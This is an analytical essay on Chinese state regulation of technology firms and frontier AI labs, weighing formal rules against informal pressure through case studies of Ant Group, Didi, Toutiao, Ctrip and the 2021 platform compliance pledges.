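# Informal state pressure and written rules in the governance of Chinese frontier AI labs

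## Written rules and informal pressure in Chinese technology regulation

The Chinese state steers its technology companies through published rules and informal pressure. The published rules are laws, regulations, ministry measures and penalty decisions. Informal pressure consists of requests and warnings that rest on no published order. Officials call managers to meetings, pass on unpublished instructions, or pursue one problem intensively for a few months and then stop. Both methods now reach the country's frontier labs, the companies that train AI models near the most capable level available, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team.

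Some of these companies have also published commitments about their future conduct. A foreign government seeking an AI safety agreement with China would need to know how much it can learn from these commitments, and what kind of pressure changes a company's behaviour. Much of the evidence predates the AI labs and comes from the campaign against internet platforms that regulators began in late 2020 and from the routine policing of news apps and travel sites.

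### The written instruments

China's written rules form a hierarchy. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its standing committee passes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies, often jointly, issue measures and provisions, which rank lower still but also bind companies. For years, China governed the internet only through rules ranking below laws. As of December 2015, according to Yamamoto's Japanese commentary on China's online news rules, the legislature had a draft cybersecurity bill but had passed no internet law. It has since passed laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes these laws as the foundation for narrower rules on recommendation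 algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

China regulates AI mainly through ministry measures, such as the Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. A measure can sound demanding without making clear what a company must do. Since March 2022, platforms have had to make their recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy", a duty that researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, judge too vague to enforce. Such vague wording leaves officials a lot of room to explain in private what they want.

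Standards add technical detail to the written rules. In December 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced that the first national standards for large AI models, which set requirements for performance, safety and service, had taken effect. By then developers had used the accompanying tests for more than a thousand evaluation tasks, according to a weekly bulletin (2025) from China's National Engineering Research Center for industrial control security.

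The lowest tier consists of non-binding frameworks and pledges. In November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, issued a "Self-Discipline Convention" on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A research institute of the industry ministry led the effort. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures, which range from trust systems to inclusive access.

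Regulators use industry pledges to try out rules. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms. The alliance drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data and respect users' right to choose. Two years later the CAC and three other agencies signed binding provisions that let users switch the recommendations off. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) treats the pledges, standards and certificates of those years as a rough sketch of later rules. Such a pledge can therefore be a good predictor of the next regulation, whether or not companies keep it.

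### The informal instruments

The most visible informal tool is the summons (*yuetan*). A regulator calls a company's managers to a meeting, tells them what is wrong and demands changes, without a court or a formal penalty. The procedure has a written basis in rules on internet news services, which took effect in June 2015 and which China Justice Observer (2020) lists as valid nationwide. The rules allow officials to summon a company's head or chief editor. Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* lists ten circumstances that justify a summons, including slow handling of illegal information. Officials add their notes of the meeting to the company's annual inspection record, and a company that ignores the demands risks heavy fines, the loss of its licence or closure. The 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law gave competition regulators a similar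 power. Ng, in an analysis for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes the summons as a step between administrative guidance and investigation that has no direct legal effect but often precedes action that does.

Sheehan's account of the news app Toutiao shows how informal pressure works. Toutiao belongs to ByteDance, which later created TikTok, and uses an algorithm to pick the stories each reader sees. Over three days in September 2017, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran three articles criticising such algorithms, with Toutiao as the chief target. In December the Beijing branch of the CAC called in Toutiao's managers and lectured them for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao closed its "Society" channel and gave users a default "New Era" channel, named after a slogan of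 Xi Jinping's. Management announced that the change would help promote the spirit of the recent party congress. But in April 2018 two regulators called the company in again, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the founder apologised in public.

The *People's Daily* articles were themselves a form of state pressure. Lower-level officials learn from state media coverage which problems to take up, and companies learn which business to avoid.

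A summons can also fail to change a company's conduct. In August 2025 the market regulator of Guizhou province summoned five travel platforms, including Ctrip (Trip.com in English), over practices such as forcing merchants to deal with one platform only. In September the regulator of the city of Zhengzhou summoned Ctrip separately and formally ordered it to correct its conduct. Ng finds that Ctrip made no real progress after either summons. In January 2026 SAMR opened its own investigation, and in July it imposed fines and confiscated gains totaling 5.18 billion yuan (about $720 million) for what Ng calls the same practices.

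Ng concludes that provincial officials have little leverage. Zhengzhou's order was written, but it had no more effect on Ctrip than Guizhou's talk had. The agency's rank seems to have mattered more than the form of its demand. Toutiao's summons also came from a local office, but that office had the backing of three months of hostile party newspaper coverage.

Summonses are common. In 2025 internet regulators summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, warned 1,646 and fined 521, or about eleven summonses for every fine, according to CAC figures in Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). A summons is a mild measure, but the same authorities also used harsher ones, shutting down 9,637 sites and apps.

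Officials often combine a summons with a campaign, a set period of intensive enforcement against one problem. On 22 September 2025 the CAC declared a two-month campaign against online content that stirs up hostility. The next day it announced that it had summoned and penalised Toutiao and UCWeb, Alibaba's browser company, according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba's Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). PYMNTS reported that Toutiao welcomed the scrutiny and promised a task force on trolling and non-compliant content. Such a response begins what Chinese officials call rectification, the changes a company makes under a regulator's supervision. Summonses can also closely follow new written rules. SAMR's new antitrust guidelines for platforms came out in February 2026, and within weeks Beijing regulators summoned twelve platforms and promised tougher action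 against repeat offenders, according to Jiemian News' *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies*.

Window guidance, the unpublished instructions that officials give to companies, leaves the least evidence. After DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its leadership, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. Carnegie Endowment researchers collected these reports from the press, and no published order supports them. Press reports are also the source for the mid-2026 meetings that officials held with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) about limiting foreign access to Chinese models, and again there is no published order. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas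 access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report of these meetings that relied on three anonymous sources.

### The agencies and what companies need from them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) dates from 2014. It is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also acts as a government body. It first regulated online content and later took on cybersecurity, data and AI. Labs need the CAC to register their public AI services, and it registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The CAC can also have apps removed from app stores, as happened to ByteDance, and it controls a fund that holds small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

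SAMR took over competition policy in 2018 from three separate agencies. It also handles consumer protection and national standards. It decides whether a merger or an exclusive contract is lawful, and it can impose the largest fines.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology relies less on punishment. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in practice leads the alliance that drafted the 2019 pledge, and it tests and certifies AI products. Certificates do not give companies full legal protection, but they help them sell to government buyers and see where the rules are heading.

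Other bodies are sometimes involved. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, prohibited the foreign purchase of the AI start-up Manus and told all parties to withdraw from the deal, as CMS's *China regulatory update* records. This decision was formal and public, unlike the talks about foreign access to models, but it had a similar aim of keeping AI in China.

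### Zhang's dynamic pyramid

The legal scholar Angela Zhang offers the best-known explanation of why regulators suddenly crack down on a problem they ignored for ten years. Her book *High Wire* (2024) compares the system to acrobats in a human pyramid on a tightrope. Zhang calls this the dynamic pyramid and identifies its three features as hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, describes a hierarchy of four tiers. Party leaders are at the top, and their legitimacy rests on growth, stability and nationalism, which can conflict. Below them are the regulators, then the companies, and finally the consumers and small merchants, who have the least say. Regulators tend to underreact for several reasons. Their careers depend on the leaders, who want a technology industry that can compete abroad, so an official who disciplines a successful company takes a personal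 risk for little reward. Corruption has also slowed officials, as has the fear of anti-corruption inspectors, which makes inaction the safest course. Local governments, meanwhile, protect the big companies in their territory.

When a crisis breaks out or the leaders signal displeasure, the incentives reverse. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, Zhang explained that officials then "err on the side of doing too much", because each agency wants to show its loyalty and courts do little to restrain it. Investors add to the pressure. In December 2020, SAMR announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, and the company lost over $100 billion in market value the next trading day, more than thirty-five times the fine it paid four months later. Its shares rose when the fine came.

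Volatility is the resulting swing from lax to harsh regulation and back. A lack of information widens the swing. News of the damage loses accuracy as it climbs the same hierarchy, so leaders learn late that a crackdown has gone too far and then reverse it abruptly. Zhang's earlier article, *Agility Over Stability* (2022), had already traced policy swings to concentrated power and poor information. The crackdown on platforms lasted about eighteen months.

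Fragility refers to the aftermath of an intervention. Investors lose confidence and companies pull back, yet the original problem often remains. Yan notes that the platform industry stayed about as concentrated as before. Officials then ease off to repair the economy and abuses build up again, so each intervention helps create the conditions for the next. Zhang expects the same pattern in AI, and warned in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that a lax approach now "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

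The model fits the platform crackdown well, but Zhang built it on that case. It is weaker on timing. Yeo, in another review of *High Wire*, points out that nobody has identified the conditions under which regulators would crack down on generative AI. Yeo also doubts Zhang's claim that the CAC lacks capacity, given the agency's political power.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, as in 2020 and 2021, and loosens control when both technology and the economy look weak, as after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since DeepSeek released R1, the labs have been confident but the economy has been weak, so this theory does not clearly predict whether Beijing will tighten or loosen control over them.

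If Zhang is right, a promise that a company makes during a crackdown mostly shows that the company is under pressure. The company is likely to keep the promise while the pressure lasts and become less strict about it when leaders ease the pressure.

### Bargaining and partnership

Sheehan gives a less dramatic account of where AI rules come from. Top leaders set a direction but rarely write the rules, which emerge from what Sheehan calls a policy funnel. Its four layers are real-world events, party ideology, a "world of ideas" in which academics, journalists and companies argue, and finally the bureaucracies that draft the text. Companies can win changes during this process. They persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis", and in 2023 lobbying and academic criticism softened the draft rules on generative AI.

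I do not think this contradicts Zhang as much as it first appears to.

Sheehan explains how officials write rules, and Zhang explains how they enforce them. Officials can draft rules slowly and with room for debate but still enforce them suddenly. In Sheehan's chronology, the CAC left much to companies from 2015 to 2019 and took a far harder line from 2020 to 2022.

Cheng and Lim question whether the state influences AI companies mainly through coercion. They describe it as an investor, a regulator and a buyer. As an investor, it holds an average of only 6.17% across fifteen companies that Beijing has designated AI "national champions", and it has no stake in ten of them. It gains influence through board seats, through founders' seats in political bodies, and through "golden shares", stakes of around 1% that carry a veto over major decisions.

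In their account, the state as regulator often funds companies instead of punishing them. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models. Local governments are also lenient when it serves their interests. Wuhan, for example, allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before any national law settled who would be liable for an accident. When the state is a buyer, it restricts how companies may use government data, so contracts benefit them less than outsiders assume.

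Cheng and Lim draw on annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, which show formal ties well but would not show an unpublished instruction. They concede that they cannot capture every channel of state influence. Many of their examples also involve cities competing to attract a company, which gives those cities reasons to be lenient that the CAC does not share.

They write that companies align with the state through an "internalized awareness of political expectations". Officials do not need to summon a lab that correctly guesses what they want, so the absence of visible pressure does not show that the lab acted freely.

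### When a promise predicts conduct

A published commitment predicts conduct if knowing of it should change one's forecast of what the company will do. Let *C* stand for the conduct in question, *S* for the fact that the company has promised it, and *B* for everything else one knows, including the rules in force and the company's record. The promise predicts conduct when

P(*C* | *S*, *B*) ≠ P(*C* | *B*).

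In a hypothetical group of ten labs, five promise to publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. If four of those five publish and only one of the other five does, learning that a lab has promised raises the estimated chance that it will publish from 50% to 80%. If four labs in each group publish, the chance is 80% with or without the promise, so the promise is uninformative even though most signers kept it. A promise to obey a law that companies already obey is uninformative for the same reason.

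A signature can help predict whether a lab will publish even if signing doesn't cause it to. A lab that already meant to publish may sign because signing doesn't change its plans. Its signature is still useful to a forecaster. But someone designing an agreement needs to know whether signing would change a reluctant lab's behavior, and the willing lab's signature gives no reason to think it would.

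Conditions in China make it hard to test whether companies' promises predict their conduct. One test compares companies that signed a pledge with those that did not, but when an agency gathers a whole industry to sign, there may be no non-signers worth comparing. Another compares a company's conduct before and after it makes a promise, but promises tend to arrive together with pressure. ByteDance's founder pledged to bring Toutiao's algorithms into line with national values just after the CAC had blocked the app's downloads, so any later improvement could be due to the pledge or the block.

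Specific promises are easier to check than vague ones. Signers of the 2026 convention on AI agents promised "inclusive access", which is too vague for anyone to show that a signer has breached it. In February 2026 Beijing's market regulator told twelve platforms to stop suggesting that customers who paid extra would get train tickets first, and anyone with the app could check whether a platform had complied. TechNode's *China tightens oversight of online ticket platforms, targets paid priority purchase claims* (2026) describes the demand in detail. In June three national agencies summoned seven platforms over deceptive train ticket sales, and Caixin's *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices* (2026) names two that had been at the February meeting.

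The same four questions apply to every case, from Ant Group to the AI labs:

1. What did the published rules require?
2. What did officials ask for informally?
3. What did the company do?
4. How do outsiders know?

The answer to the fourth question determines how far the answers to the others can be trusted. Toutiao's users could see that a channel had disappeared, and SAMR published its findings against Ctrip. But the only source for Toutiao's 2025 task force is the company itself, and the only sources for the DeepSeek passports are press reports. Regulators also choose which summonses to announce, and window guidance that works quietly may never become public. The CAC gives a total of 5,811 summonses but no figure for how many of the summoned companies then complied.

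## Ant Group and Didi: listings stopped or punished, 2020 to 2023

In the autumn of 2020, Ant Group, the Alibaba financial affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, was preparing to sell about $35 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. McGregor (2020) put its expected valuation at roughly $310 billion, more than that of any of China's four big state-owned banks. Trading was due to start on 5 November, but regulators stopped the sale that week. Eight months later, the ride-hailing company Didi completed a share sale in New York, and within four days the CAC ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. Neither company had clear warning in any published rule that its listing was at risk.

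### Ant's suspended share sale

In October, days before the planned listing, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai criticising China's financial regulation and accusing the banks of a "pawn-shop mentality", Finextra reported. HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022) describes the speech as a direct challenge to the regulation's legitimacy.

On Monday 2 November, the central bank, the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration jointly summoned Ma and Ant's chairman and chief executive. The state-owned China Daily listed who attended but did not report what officials told them. Fortune (2020) reported that regulators had warned Ant that it would face the same limits on capital and leverage as banks. A lender under such limits must keep more of its own money behind each loan, so it can lend less and earns a lower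 return. Regulators had just released draft rules on online lending for comment. IBS Intelligence reported that the regulation had changed the day before the suspension, but the draft was not binding.

The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) is a few sentences long. In it, the exchange gives two grounds, the summons and a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology, and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing". It cites one article of the measures on registering share sales and one article of its own review rules.

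Both articles were already in force, so the suspension had a written basis, though an odd one. The rules let the exchange halt a listing over material matters. Ant had reported the change in the regulatory environment as one such matter, and the exchange treated the summons to Monday's meeting with officials as another. It suspended the listing on Tuesday, although the order cited no rule that Ant had broken and no change in Ant's own business.

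On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, and Hong Kong halted its half of the sale within an hour of the news. On 5 November Ant and its underwriters announced that they were stopping the Shanghai offering and returning investors' money. On its website, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) called this "a decision made by the issuer and the lead underwriters" and praised it as responsible, which gives the misleading impression that Ant chose freely.

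It is less certain who gave the original instruction. Chandler, McGregor and Barrett (2021) write in *How Didi’s data debacle doomed China’s love affair with Wall Street* that President Xi Jinping personally stopped the sale, but the published order carries only the exchange's name. Some commentators suspected political infighting, but Angela Zhang attributed the reversal in the HKU Bulletin to the regulatory hierarchy that the dynamic pyramid model describes.

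Ant's rectification began in December 2020. On 12 April 2021, two days after SAMR fined Alibaba for abusing its market power, the financial regulators called Ant in again. According to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021), their demands included correcting unfair competition in Ant's digital payment business. The November 2020 order had not mentioned payments. The process lasted until 2023, when regulators publicly fined Ant, more than two years after the summons and the suspension had ended its share sale.

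### Didi's decision to go ahead

Didi filed confidentially for a New York listing in April 2021. It had 493 million annual users, earned 90% of its revenue from ride-hailing in China, and held detailed records of who travelled where and when.

The Edge Singapore's *China asked Didi to delay IPO on data concern three months ago*, a Bloomberg story from early July, reports that regulators including the CAC had asked Didi in meetings to postpone its IPO because they feared that the disclosures required for a US listing could put its data in foreign hands. Other press reports add that the CAC was uneasy about sensitive information in Didi's maps and wanted a thorough internal security review before any listing. Euronews (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the agency only suggested a delay.

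All these accounts rest on anonymous sources. Didi says it never received an explicit warning, but officials could have voiced concern and suggested waiting without giving anything Didi would call a warning. Window guidance often leaves this kind of doubt, which can suit both sides.

Didi didn't need the CAC's permission to list in New York, because the CAC had no formal power to stop a foreign listing and had never stopped one. Most Chinese companies that list in the United States do so through an offshore holding company, so they don't need direct approval from China's securities regulators either. In the South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing*, a regulatory source in Beijing complained that Didi had gone ahead without completing a data security assessment, but conceded that this was not yet an established part of the listing process. A source close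 to Didi argued that regulators would have stopped the sale if there had really been a problem.

Didi had strong reasons to hurry its IPO. It had just reported its first quarterly profit since 2018, after losing $1.6 billion in 2020, and its early investors wanted a payout. Senior managers had granted themselves stock options worth $3 billion. Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, thought Didi feared that a postponed IPO would never happen. Ant's postponed share sale had given it reason for that fear.

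Didi began trading on 30 June 2021, one day before the Communist Party's centenary. It raised $4.4 billion at $14 a share.

### Eighteen months without new users

On Friday 2 July the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review of Didi. The notice, two sentences long in the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, cites national data security and suspends new user registration during the review. It does not mention Didi's New York listing. On Sunday the CAC announced that Didi's main app had collected personal information illegally and told app stores to remove it. Five days later it extended the removal to 25 other apps that Didi ran in China.

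Didi's shares fell 5.3% on the Friday and almost 20% more on the following Tuesday, when they closed at $12.59. By then the review office had also opened investigations into Full Truck Alliance, a freight platform, and Boss Zhipin, a recruitment app. Both had listed in the United States in June.

Fortune's *China's regulators, in an unprecedented move, ask Didi to develop plans* (2021) carried a Bloomberg report, again from unnamed sources, that the CAC had made another private request in November, asking Didi's top executives to work out how to leave the New York exchange. Didi planned to move its listing to Hong Kong, but regulators blocked the move over further data security problems and the shares fell 44%, according to China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China's Cybersecurity Regulators?* In May 2022 more than 90% of voting shareholders backed the delisting, and Didi left New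 York in June.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC announced fines of 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for Didi and 1 million yuan each for its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu. Didi Global's *Legal and Administrative Proceedings*, part of its annual report, records that the company paid its fine in 2022 and resumed registering new users on 16 January 2023, with the review office's approval. Its active apps have returned to app stores. The rules set 45 days as the normal length of a review, but Didi could not register new users for more than eighteen months.

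### The laws behind the penalty

The CAC based the fine mainly on three laws. Only one of them, the Cybersecurity Law, was in force when Didi listed.

| Written rule | In force from | Use in Didi's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | Removal of the apps; the fine |
| Cybersecurity Review Measures, 2020 version | June 2020 | The review |
| *Didi lists in New York* | *30 June 2021* | |
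| Data Security Law | September 2021 | The fine |
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | The fine |
| Cybersecurity Review Measures, revised | February 2022 | None; they cover later listings |

The CAC explained its reasoning in a published interview, which DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates. It said Didi's violations had continued since June 2015, so the company broke each new law once it took effect. It listed sixteen violations, including taking almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, gathering 107 million pieces of facial recognition data and storing 58 million drivers' identity numbers unencrypted. On this reasoning, the CAC did not apply the new laws retroactively to the listing, which neither the decision nor the interview mentions.

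The size of the fine is harder to explain in this way. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022), it exceeded 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law. That law had been in force for about eight months of the seven years in question, and the CAC did not say how much of the fine it imposed under each law. The two executives each paid ten times the highest personal fine that DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) had reported for breaches of the review rules.

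The review had a weaker legal basis than the removal of the apps. The 2020 measures covered security risks that arise when operators of critical infrastructure buy network products and services. An IPO is not a purchase, and DigiChina's editors could not tell how the listing was legally related to the review.

### Rules rewritten after the event

Officials closed this gap quickly. On 6 July 2021, two days after the first app removal, central authorities issued a policy document on securities that called for better rules on cross-border data and on the duties of companies listed abroad. On 10 July the CAC published a draft revision of the review measures. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised, Draft for Comment)* (2021) marks each change:

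- Any operator that holds the personal information of more than 1 million users must apply for a review before it newly lists abroad. Didi had almost five hundred times as many users.
- Reviewers must consider whether a foreign government could control or misuse a company's data after the listing.
- The old text punished violations under a single article of the Cybersecurity Law. The new one refers to the whole of that law and to the Data Security Law.
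- The time for difficult cases rises from 45 working days to three months.

The securities regulator also joined the body that runs the reviews, as Zhong Lun's *Draft amended regulation to reshape China’s cybersecurity review* points out.

The final version took effect on 15 February 2022. DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022) notes that the CAC clarified that companies must apply for review before they submit listing papers to a foreign exchange. The final text also adds a requirement, absent from the draft, that companies take steps to reduce risk during the review. The CAC had demanded this of Didi in July 2021, when it stopped the company from registering new users.

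### Does informal advice outrank written law?

Didi broke no rule on listings, yet regulators ordered its apps off Chinese app stores for more than a year and fined it 8 billion yuan, and it delisted from the New York Stock Exchange. One could read this as evidence that informal advice outranks written law in China.

The CAC's wording gives some support to the claim that it punished Didi partly for ignoring advice to delay its listing. The agency accused Didi of refusing to carry out the "clear requirements" of supervising departments and of "feigning compliance", a Chinese idiom for obeying in public and defying in private. But it kept the details secret on national security grounds, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice was among those requirements.

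The claim explains less well what changed Didi's behaviour. Didi listed in New York despite private advice from the CAC in the spring of 2021. Published notices then stopped its registrations and downloads. When the CAC privately asked Didi to leave New York that November, Didi left. By then the agency had shown that it could cut Didi off from new customers in the market that supplied nearly all its revenue. Another possible explanation is that Didi had less to lose by leaving than it would have had in the spring, because its shares had already fallen and a US law of December 2020 threatened to expel Chinese companies that withheld audit papers from American regulators. Still, Ctrip's inaction after its local summonses fits the first explanation.

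Three days after opening its investigation of Didi, the CAC began investigating Full Truck Alliance and Boss Zhipin, which had also just listed in the United States, for the same stated reason. The press reports of an early warning concern Didi. If officials never warned the other two, a US listing was enough to bring a review, and Didi's defiance may explain only why its punishment was so heavy.

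Defenders of the regulators reply that both companies were at legal risk. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said at the time that Didi's "house was not in order" and that the company knew it was under scrutiny. If the CAC's findings are accurate, Didi had been breaking the Cybersecurity Law since 2017. Ant had to satisfy the exchange's rules on material changes before it could list, regardless of what Ma had said in Shanghai.

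This reply explains why regulators had something to punish, but not why they acted when they did. By the CAC's account, Didi's violations began six years before the company listed, yet the agency opened its review two days after the listing. Ant's lending business was also years old when the agencies summoned Ma. In both cases the written law provided grounds for action, but the timing seems to have been a political judgement.

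Defenders can also point out that the state wrote rules afterwards. If officials had thought private advice was enough, they would hardly have needed Article 7 of the revised measures, which states what Didi should have done. Companies can now see the threshold and the filing date in advance. But officials keep discretion under the new rules, because the list of risks ends with "other factors" and any agency in the review body can propose a review of data handling that it believes may affect national security. This leaves officials room to tell a company privately to wait.

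In June 2021, the published rules alone suggested that Didi's listing would pass without trouble. The meetings made that much less certain, but the press reported them only after the review had begun.

### What a US court could and could not find out

Didi's American investors sued, alleging that the company had concealed and disobeyed a Chinese government order to postpone the IPO. Judge Lewis Kaplan let the case go ahead in March 2024. The ruling gave outsiders an unusual chance to learn what the CAC had asked for, because US courts can compel a company to hand over documents.

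In *In re Didi Global Inc. Securities Litigation*, Kaplan (2025) recounts that Didi found more than 40,000 relevant documents and submitted them to Chinese authorities for approval. It then handed over about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with redactions, and withheld about 2,100. Its list of the withheld documents described almost every one as "government information". Didi claimed that Chinese law barred it from giving more detail. Kaplan, the judge, found this not credible and ordered a fuller list, but did not, for the time being, order Didi to produce the documents.

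Didi agreed to settle the case for $740 million while denying any wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Didi Pays $740 Million to Settle Lawsuit Over US IPO* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Didi’s $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026) reports that Kaplan gave final approval that June. Didi therefore paid once in China and again in a lawsuit over what it had told investors about China. Chinese companies that sell shares in the United States now have reason to think they may have to disclose even a regulator's private suggestions.

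Didi's public statements were not much help to outsiders either. Two days after the review opened, Didi thanked the regulator and promised to cooperate, and it wrote in its annual report that it "fully cooperated" in 2022. But the CAC found in July 2022 that Didi had not made complete and thorough reforms when told to. Both accounts may be true of different months, but the only sources are the company and the agency that fined it.

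### What other companies learned

A CAC official promised to publicise typical cases and "let each case be a warning" to companies. Schaefer summed up the message as "you may list overseas only so long as your house is in order".

Investors reacted when the reviews began, and the Hong Kong shares of Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan fell. Chandler and colleagues reported that Chinese technology giants had lost more than $800 billion in value since February 2021, but much of that loss came before the Didi review, and antitrust cases contributed to it. Capital Brief puts Didi's value at about $67.5 billion at its IPO and $18.8 billion in March 2024, a drop of about forty times the Chinese fine. The CAC did not cause all of that drop, since Chinese technology shares fell broadly in those years, but a manager who looked only at the fine would badly underestimate what Didi's investors lost.

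The evidence on listing plans is mostly forecasts. When the review began, the delivery company Lalamove had just filed confidentially for a US listing of at least $1 billion, and Bloomberg called it a test of whether other companies would still list there. In Yicai Global's *China Wants to Vet Overseas IPOs by Firms With Data*, a managing director predicted that start-ups would list in more predictable places. China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China’s New Cybersecurity Review Measures* predicted that the rules would steer companies towards Hong Kong, because the Chinese word for "foreign" in the text probably excludes Hong Kong.

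That wording makes it hard to separate the effect of Didi's punishment from the effect of the written rule. A company that chose Hong Kong after February 2022 might have feared punishment like Didi's, or it might simply have read Article 7 and wanted to avoid a review. A cleaner test would be a company that changed its plans between July 2021 and February 2022, when Didi's case was public and the new rule was not yet in force. Even then, the draft rule was already available, and a careful company would have expected something like it to take effect.

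Didi also chose to list in Hong Kong. In August 2025 it still hoped to do so but had no date, although its business in China had recovered to an average of 37.1 million transactions a day.

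## The 34 platform companies that pledged to obey the law in April 2021

On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants into exclusive deals. Three days later it summoned 34 internet companies, gave them a month to correct their conduct and told them to pledge publicly to obey the law. All 34 did so within the week. They included Didi, which listed in New York eleven weeks after signing, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which now also train large AI models. Regulators have since fined or summoned many of the signers, so five years of conduct can be compared with the pledges.

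### Alibaba's fine and its supervised rectification

SAMR fined Alibaba for "choose one of two", the practice of telling merchants to sell on either one platform or its rival, but not both. China's Anti-Monopoly Law already prohibited dominant companies from demanding this without good reason, and SAMR based the fine on that prohibition.

SAMR first had to show that Alibaba was dominant. Xie explains in *A First Look at the RMB 18.2 Billion Anti-Monopoly Penalty Decision* that platforms had often assumed they competed with physical shops as well as with each other, which made their market power look small. SAMR excluded physical shops and found that Alibaba had held more than 60% of the online market for five years. Since 2015 the company had told merchants, in contracts or by word of mouth, not to open shops on rival platforms or join their promotions, and it used staff and software to catch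 those who did. It sent more customer traffic to merchants who complied, and it removed the others from promotions and lowered them in search results.

The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic revenue and three times the previous antitrust record. SAMR published its first letter of administrative guidance alongside the fine. In the letter, SAMR told Alibaba to review its own business, report mergers above the legal threshold, and stop using its rules, data and algorithms against competitors. SAMR also gave broader advice on training staff and maintaining fair competition.

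SAMR supervised the rectification and in 2024 declared it complete. SAMR was judging its own supervision, but outsiders could check part of the result. Anyone can open the Alibaba and JD.com apps and see whether a merchant sells on both. A quiet demotion in search results is much harder to prove, even for the affected merchant.

### The meeting of 13 April

SAMR held the meeting jointly with the CAC and the national tax agency. It told the companies to review their own practices, correct any violations they found within a month and pledge to follow the law. Caixin's *Beijing to Big Tech* (2021) reports that platforms that kept breaking the rules after that would be "severely punished". Besides forced exclusivity, the agencies named abuse of market dominance, breaches of data privacy, tolerance of fake goods, and spending heavily to capture the market for group buying, in which neighbours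 pool their grocery orders.

SAMR published the pledges on its website in three batches between Wednesday and Friday. Bloomberg's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China’s Antitrust Laws* (2021) reports that the agency asked the public to help hold the companies to their pledges and promised follow-up inspections.

The companies made their pledges publicly, but in response to a summons, so the pledges were a product of informal pressure. Because no company chose whether to sign, the signatures didn't show which companies were willing to change. There were also fewer than 34 independent signers. The list in KrASIA's *After fining Alibaba, China turns scrutiny to 33 more big tech companies* includes the delivery service Ele.me and the grocery chain Hema, both owned by Alibaba.

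### Specific and vague promises

The companies repeated much of what officials had just told them. The South China Morning Post's *JD.com, Meituan and ByteDance among the first to pledge antitrust compliance* reported that the first statements "strictly toed the line" of the meeting. Jordan News quoted a group of signers, including ByteDance, Baidu and the travel company Ctrip, as promising to "ensure fair competition" and "not abuse market dominance". Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, said it would "consciously maintain market order".

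These phrases are too vague to test directly. "Market order" has no fixed meaning. "Not abuse market dominance" has a legal meaning, but testing compliance requires defining the market, measuring the company's share and weighing its justifications, as SAMR did with Alibaba over four months.

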